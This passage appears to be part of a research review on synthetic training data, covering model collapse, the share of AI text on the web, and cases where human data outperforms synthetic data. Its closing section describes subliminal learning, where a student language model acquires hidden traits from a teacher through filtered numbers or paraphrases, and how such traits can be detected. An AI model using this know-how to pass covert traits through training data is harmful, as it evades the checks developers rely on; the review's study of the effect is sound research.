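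Schaeffer and colleagues find four of the definitions in an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper alone. In that paper's language-model experiment, perplexity first rose, then partly recovered and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this counts as collapse only under the definition about invented data. That reading is a little too generous, because a lasting increase of 12.5% also meets the second definition. But the models in the experiment were far from the useless ones that newspaper articles about the paper predicted.

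### Missing data and wrong data

The fifth definition, a changed scaling law, comes from *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024). A few words are very common and a great many are rare, and the same may be true of facts and skills. In the paper's simplest model, the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−β), and a student answers correctly about an item only if it saw that item in training.

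Suppose a generator never mentions anything beyond rank k. A student that trains on T examples of its output has an error that scales as

T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

The first part falls with more data. The second is the share of real cases that the generator never covers. If β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the two parts are equal at a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Beyond that, more output from the same generator hardly helps.

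The cut-off can come from a setting that discards improbable words or from the generator's limited training data. If each generator trains on T₀ examples, every generation adds about T₀^(−(β−1)/β) to the error. The error therefore grows with the number of generations but shrinks when each generator trains on more examples.

The researchers also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large common divisors are rare in random pairs, and the generator's output contained too few of them. A student trained on real data kept learning new divisors in sudden steps, while one trained on the generator's output stopped learning them and its accuracy levelled off.

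In this theory, a little real data is enough to restart progress eventually. If a share π of the training data is real, the flat stretch in the learning curve lasts for roughly k^β/π examples, and then the error falls again. In the example above, a 1% share of real data would end the flat stretch at around 100 million examples.

That seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which any fixed share of synthetic data permanently keeps the error above some level, but the synthetic data in the two papers has different flaws. Here the generator leaves out rare items but answers correctly about all the others, so real examples can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generator's answers are wrong, and they continue to bias the student however many real examples it sees. A developer can fix omissions by adding natural text, but has to find and remove errors.

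### Conditions for stable training

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from whether models collapse to the conditions under which they do. If nobody keeps any real data, each round needs a larger dataset than the last. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of estimating an average from values with variance 1. If the first dataset has n real samples and round t has nₜ synthetic ones, the squared error after T rounds is

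1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_(T−1).

If every round uses a dataset of the same size, the error grows steadily. If each dataset is twice as large as the one before, the total error never exceeds 2/n, twice the error of the first model. Slower growth can also keep the error bounded, as long as dataset size grows somewhat faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. A biased estimation method needs even faster growth. Doubling quickly becomes expensive, since the dataset is about a thousand times its original size after ten rounds.

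Fresh real data is a better safeguard, and synthetic data can even help when combined with it. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study training in which each round combines new real data with the previous model's output, and older data is no longer available. This can happen when privacy law limits how long a company may store personal data.

Take the same task of estimating an average, with n new real samples and n synthetic ones in each round. If the real samples get weight w, the squared error v settles where

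v = w²/n + (1 − w)² (v + 1/n).

Using only the real samples (w = 1) gives an error of 1/n. Weighting real and synthetic samples equally gives 0.67/n. The best choice is w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives 0.62/n. The synthetic samples help because they carry information from earlier real samples that have since been deleted. Training on all the real samples would have been better still if the earlier ones had been kept.

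He et al. find the same best weight in several other kinds of estimation. They show that treating real and synthetic examples alike is never the best choice, and can be arbitrarily far from the best when most of the data is synthetic. But to apply the right weights, a developer has to know which examples are synthetic. They mention watermarks and statistical detectors as ways to tell, but neither identifies all AI text on the web.

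Models can learn from other models as well as from their own earlier versions. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these relationships as a network, with arrows from each source to the models that train on its output. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a source that never changes, such as natural data or a frozen model trained on it.

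A model can collapse even when it learns from a stable source, meaning that its error rises far above that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In one of the paper's examples, a model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second model learns from both the first model and a stable source, and it also collapses. The condition explains why ordinary distillation is safe in this respect, since the teacher is frozen and learned from natural data.

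### Verification as a guard

A verifier can also keep errors from spreading. Feng and colleagues found in their eigenvalue and news experiments that models trained on unselected output did worse than the model that generated it, even with extra data. Selecting the output with even an imperfect verifier could reverse this.

These experiments covered one round of generation, so they don't show that a verifier keeps working over many rounds. PaLM 2 gained from three rounds of checked answers on MATH, but the small English-German translation model got worse in its second round of metric-selected translations. In every round, a model can learn more of what the metric wrongly rewards.

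A verifier of correctness also can't restore what is missing from a model's outputs, such as a rare fact, because it only chooses among them. Selecting for variety addresses this more directly, though it can preserve only the variety that the generator still has. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, selected generated images that differed from one another, which slowed the loss of variety and improved image quality in later rounds.

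### Is collapse already under way?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

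AI detectors make different mistakes on different kinds of page. The team corrected for this using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when the web had very little AI text. This makes their figure more reliable than a count of flagged pages, but its uncertainty range, 22.9% to 24.4%, still depends on how well the test texts represent the web.

The share of pages containing AI text varies widely across the web. The researchers grouped sites by PageRank, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how well connected those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, which include Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and large institutions, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites. The two least central groups accounted for about four fifths of the increase since 2021. English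 pages had more AI text than pages in other languages, and government and university sites had less than commercial ones.

Training data may contain a larger or smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole. The 24% is a share of pages, not tokens, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Filters also discard most of a crawl. They may remove the low-quality pages where AI text is common, but a classifier that gives high scores to text resembling good answers could also score polished AI writing highly.

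A large share of AI text on the web does not prove that it has harmed any model. To measure the harm, researchers would have to train identical models on equal samples of crawls from different years. Even then, a difference could come from other changes in the web, such as more advertising or fewer sites that allow crawling. Kang and colleagues concluded from a single round of training that rewritten pages did no harm of this kind, while training on textbooks written from scratch by models produced some of the patterns that collapse theories predict. However, their data came from known prompts, whereas the AI text on the web comes from many models used for many purposes.

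### Is the alarm overstated?

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many of the most alarming results come from experiments in which each model trains only on the output of the last. In practice, synthetic text is added to older human text, and developers have stored crawls from before AI text was common. Datasets are also growing, and filters are improving. Under these conditions, the researchers don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

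They also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. In the copying model from the start of this section, the expected number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to

D × H,

where D is the size of the dataset and H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text that they cite, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the beginning of a total collapse.

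Xie and Hu (2026) disagree with this view in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describing collapse as generally irreversible and saying that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Collapse is irreversible if the original data is gone, but a developer who still has that data can train a new model on it. Whether a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse depends on how collapse is defined, as *Strong Model Collapse* shows.

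The timescale argument has a more serious weakness, because rare items disappear long before everything else does. An item expected to appear once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round of copying, whether the dataset has a thousand tokens or a quadrillion. A larger dataset protects items of a given rarity, but rarer items always remain at risk.

Image models can also lose variety much faster than their variance suggests. Shi and colleagues began with 32,768 small photographs and trained each new model only on the previous model's images. They measured novelty as the average distance between a generated image and the most similar training image. Novelty fell almost exponentially, and after several rounds the models could do little more than copy their training images. The images still covered much the same range but clustered tightly within it. Larger starting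 datasets slowed the decline, and the team reports the same pattern when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of accumulated real and synthetic images.

Accumulation may not protect rare features either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem limits the average error, which can stay low while a model gets worse on unusual cases. In their test with pictures of faces, the accumulating models kept broad differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories became less common in the images they generated. The models could still reproduce these details when given a photograph that contained them, but a model passes on to the next one only the details that appear in the images it generates.

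Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They expect models to lose some rare data, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They add that the losses may affect small or marginalised groups most, about whom there is less text. They object to predictions that models will become useless, which they think draw attention away from this more likely harm.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied a broader version of the same loss, which they call knowledge collapse and define as a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. They asked whether many different models would resist it better than one. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, fine-tuned each copy on its own part, and had every copy generate new text. They then pooled and shuffled this text,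 divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Four models gave the lowest perplexity averaged over the ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time. Using several models helped more when the models were bigger, and it still helped when 10% of the data in each round was original text.

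This supports the idea that different models can dilute one another's errors, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge, because perplexity on Wikipedia articles does not measure the range of ideas in a model's answers. The models were also copies of one another, trained on different parts of the same small dataset. Commercial models differ in more ways, but they also share much of their training data, so their errors may be less independent than those in the experiment.

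Stored crawls protect older knowledge better than new knowledge. A collection that ends in 2021 keeps the rare facts people had written down by then, but it has nothing about a species described in 2025 or a dialect word that spread in 2026. For those, a model depends on newer text, where the few human pages on a rare subject may be outnumbered by pages that repeat what earlier models had learned. Shumailov and colleagues therefore call for preserving the original data and maintaining access to new text that models did not write.

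## Where does human data still win?

Human text helps models retain rare cases over many rounds of training. It can also beat synthetic data in a single round, often because the teacher model lacks something people know.

### Languages the teacher cannot write well

A teacher model that is weak in a language can't supply good translations in it. For additional lower-resource languages, Google used human translations from two datasets, SMOL and GATITOS, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*. GATITOS is a list of about 4,000 dictionary entries in 170 languages. The team wanted more variety and writing systems in the training data, and did not test whether synthetic translations would have worked as well.

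Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *SMOL*, paid professionals to translate 863 English sentences into 81 languages and up to 584 short English documents into 100 languages. Each sentence mattered in such a small set, so an algorithm repeatedly picked the one with the largest share of common words that the set still lacked. In a trial on existing translations, this gave a ChrF score of 31.7, compared with 30.5 for random sentences. On a full web crawl, however, the algorithm tended to pick nonsense strings full of useful words, so a researcher checked the sentences and edited them where necessary.

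Fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash on SMOL and GATITOS raised its average ChrF score from 35.6 to 39.4 for the languages in the sentence set, and from 36.9 to 41.0 for those in the document set. Without fine-tuning, putting ten well-chosen SMOL translations in the prompt gave more than half of that gain.

The team trained only on translation out of English. In the other direction, all the languages share the same English sentences, so one pass over the data repeats each English sentence about 115 times. A model trained that way overfitted and got worse at everything.

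Caswell and colleagues did not compare SMOL with synthetic translations, so their results show only that a little human data helps. But MBR decoding and QE reranking both use a metric to choose among candidate translations, so they would be hard to use for SMOL's languages without a reliable one. The researchers could not even check the fluency of their human translations, because no trusted language model covers all of these languages.

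### Idiom and local knowledge

Text generated by a teacher model can be fluent but contain little about the place where people speak the language. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text from Nemotron-CC into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either these translations or HPLT 2.0, a collection of web text in the original languages.

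The models trained on translations did much better on general benchmarks. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, they matched the final score of the HPLT models after only 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% ahead. However, the two corpora also differed in their sources and quality filters, and the researchers acknowledge that better English source pages could account for the whole lead.

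The result was different when Norwegian models were tested on material written by Norwegians. Throughout training, models trained on native text did better than those trained on translations at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster. They also had a higher average score across all 33 Norwegian test settings. The models trained on translations did better only on some tests, including Norwegian versions of two English benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

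Many multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, which favours translated training data. For example, when a question about American football is translated into Norwegian, a page translated from English is more likely to help answer it than a page written in Norway. Idahl and colleagues looked for this overlap by finding the 20 training documents closest in meaning to each benchmark question. For the science questions in ARC-Challenge, 82% of these documents came from the translated corpus, but for HellaSwag only 53% did. These results make the higher scores from translated data weaker evidence of general ability in the language, though they don't prove that the overlap caused those scores.

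Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes. Swedish models trained on the output of three translation systems scored almost the same on the benchmarks, though human raters had found clear differences in quality between the systems. When another language model judged the fluency of text written by models in five languages, the models trained on better translations won more often. All of them at least matched the models trained on native text. But in a small blind test, human readers preferred the models trained on native text in five of six languages, though half of the 482 judgements were for Swedish.

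Native text has an advantage only where enough of it exists. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) covers web text in almost 200 languages. In up to 25 of these, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. Most of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. The dataset has 1 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 178 billion in the translated MultiSynt/MT. Idahl and colleagues did not test whether their translations help in such small languages. They recommend using translated text alongside native text, not instead of it.

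### The last few human examples

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) measured what happens as synthetic examples gradually replace human ones. It used four datasets for checking whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text. For each text, GPT-3.5 wrote a new claim or question with its answer, after seeing three human examples. Ashok and May then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number the same.

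The table shows BLEU scores on the question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | All human | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human data with machine-generated data usually lowered scores only slightly, and on ROPES the score rose. Replacing the last 10% lowered every score. In a second experiment with 5,000 examples, including 125 human-written ones raised the average score over three runs from 19.1 to 38.4 on CoQA and from 59.6 to 69.5 on ROPES. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data.

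Lack of variety doesn't explain the drop. The synthetic claims had fewer duplicates than the human ones, and the synthetic questions drew on more varied parts of the text. But synthetic answers were longer, and BLEU penalises extra words. On CoQA, the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when the last human examples were removed. The share where one answer contained the other fell from 50.2% to 26.0% in one direction but stayed at 58.2% in the other. That would happen if the student still found the right answer but added words around it. So a few human examples may mainly have shown the student how long an answer should be. ROPES is different because both containment scores also fell, by about ten points.

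Another experiment supports the idea that the last human examples teach the habits of a particular dataset. Ashok and May trained students on two of the claim-checking datasets and tested them on a third. Human data was still better. With FEVER as the test, accuracy fell from 83.0% with only human data to 76.0% with only synthetic data. But the decline was steady, and a small amount of human data had no special effect.

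The researchers also estimated how many synthetic examples a human one is worth. They fitted a curve to the scores of students trained on synthetic data alone,

y = a₀ + a₁ log x,

where x is the number of examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to find how much synthetic data would give the same score. On WANLI, one of the claim-checking datasets, the 200 human examples were worth about 17,000 synthetic ones. At that rate, human examples are the cheaper choice unless each costs more than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. (The paper gives the ratio as 73 and states it the wrong way round.)

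The estimates averaged about 1,200 synthetic examples for FEVER, where the scores had stopped improving, and 282,000 for FairytaleQA. The second figure is far beyond the amounts tested, and Ashok and May warn against taking it literally.

### When the original data is available

A generator learns from existing data, so a developer with access to that data could train on the relevant part of it directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, point out that earlier studies often did not test this alternative. Those studies compared synthetic images made for a particular task with a general collection of real ones, so the synthetic images had the advantage of being more relevant to the task.

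Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2 billion captioned images. Researchers built two training sets for recognising types of aircraft, one from pictures generated by Stable Diffusion and the other from existing pictures in LAION-2B. To find the existing pictures, they could search for captions that named the aircraft or for images and captions with a similar meaning. They applied the same quality filter to both sets and fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, on each.

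| Fine-tuning images | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Across five recognition tasks, CLIP models trained on retrieved images always matched or beat those trained on generated ones. For aircraft, it took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, as measured by a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features with labelled photographs. When CLIP had to name the aircraft without this classifier, the model trained on retrieved images scored 39.5%, and the one trained on generated images scored 28.9%. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

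The generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or the wrong wheel arrangement, and the images also had blurred edges and other small flaws. To separate the effects of these two kinds of error, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion clean them up, which introduced its typical flaws but kept the engines and wheels correct. A student trained on these images was less accurate than one trained on the original photographs but much more accurate than one trained on fully generated images, so both kinds of error mattered.

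Generated images lose, although rewritten web pages have beaten their originals. A model that rewrites a page has the original in its prompt, while Stable Diffusion had only a short caption and had to generate the engines and wheels from what it had learned.

#### Have newer image generators caught up?

Newer image generators produce more convincing pictures, but *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that these pictures make worse training data. The team tested 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When the prompt contained only the class name, models trained on images from newer generators tended to recognise real photographs less well.

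The team saw the same trend when students had to locate objects as well as name them. The table gives average precision on real photographs (higher is better).

| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 3.1 |

A model trained on real photographs could recognise the generated images fairly easily, so most of them did show the right object, but they resembled one another too closely. A newer generator asked for a dog tends to produce the same kind of attractive picture repeatedly. Detailed prompts restored some of the variety, but the team wrote them by having a language model describe real training photographs, and a developer who already had those photographs would have less need for synthetic ones. Fine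 textures remained poor whatever the prompt.

This study does not repeat the retrieval test, because it compared the generated images with ImageNet rather than with images from each generator's own training data. The trend also does not hold everywhere. In *DermaFlux* (2026), classifiers trained on 6,000 skin-lesion images from a new specialised generator did better than those trained on 6,000 from an older one based on Stable Diffusion. Retrieval is impossible when the original data is secret or private, as medical images often are. Synthetic images may then be the only way to use what the generator learned.

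### Errors and hidden traits

Student models can also learn things from a teacher model that nobody intended to teach, such as factual errors. A language model wrote the English documents in SMOL, so Caswell and colleagues had three people check the facts in each one and published the findings with the data. These errors matter little for training a translation model, because a false statement can still be translated correctly, but they would matter much more for a model that answers questions.

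A fact-checker can find a false statement, but some traits leave no visible sign in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
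3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in an open Qwen model.

Teacher and student normally have to start from the same model for a trait to pass between them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, report that a student with a different starting model does not learn the trait. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect only as most consistent when both come from the same model. One explanation is that a model's weights contain accidental links between unrelated tokens. In one case,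 making "owl" more probable also made "087" more probable. A teacher with a preference for owls would then write 087 slightly more often, and a student with the same links would move towards owls as it learned to write that number. A model with different weights would have different links.

#### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

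W = W₀ + (α / r) BA.

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its strength. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights eliminated the effect. At rank 32, removing the standard system prompt that had been present during training nearly eliminated it too, cutting the rate to 12.9%.

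These results make subliminal learning look fragile in small open models. The evidence doesn't establish that it is a LoRA artifact in general, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) replicated the basic effect, which was larger in Qwen than in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. However, studies that measure only the student's answers may miss weaker changes. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured changes in the probability of each answer and found a consistent pattern in five models, including Llama 3.1.

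The student often learns something related to its teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75% of cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had mostly learned the topic, not the attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

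Number sequences are unusual training data, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, although the researchers had filtered out paraphrases that revealed those preferences. The researchers could not completely rule out small differences in meaning.

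The risk from synthetic data is therefore greatest when a model teaches itself. Checking the text more carefully may not remove the risk, but choosing a teacher built from a different starting model probably would. Developers can also inspect the student model. Amjith and colleagues compared a student's weights before and after training, looked for the words that the change made more likely, and identified the hidden trait in nearly every case.
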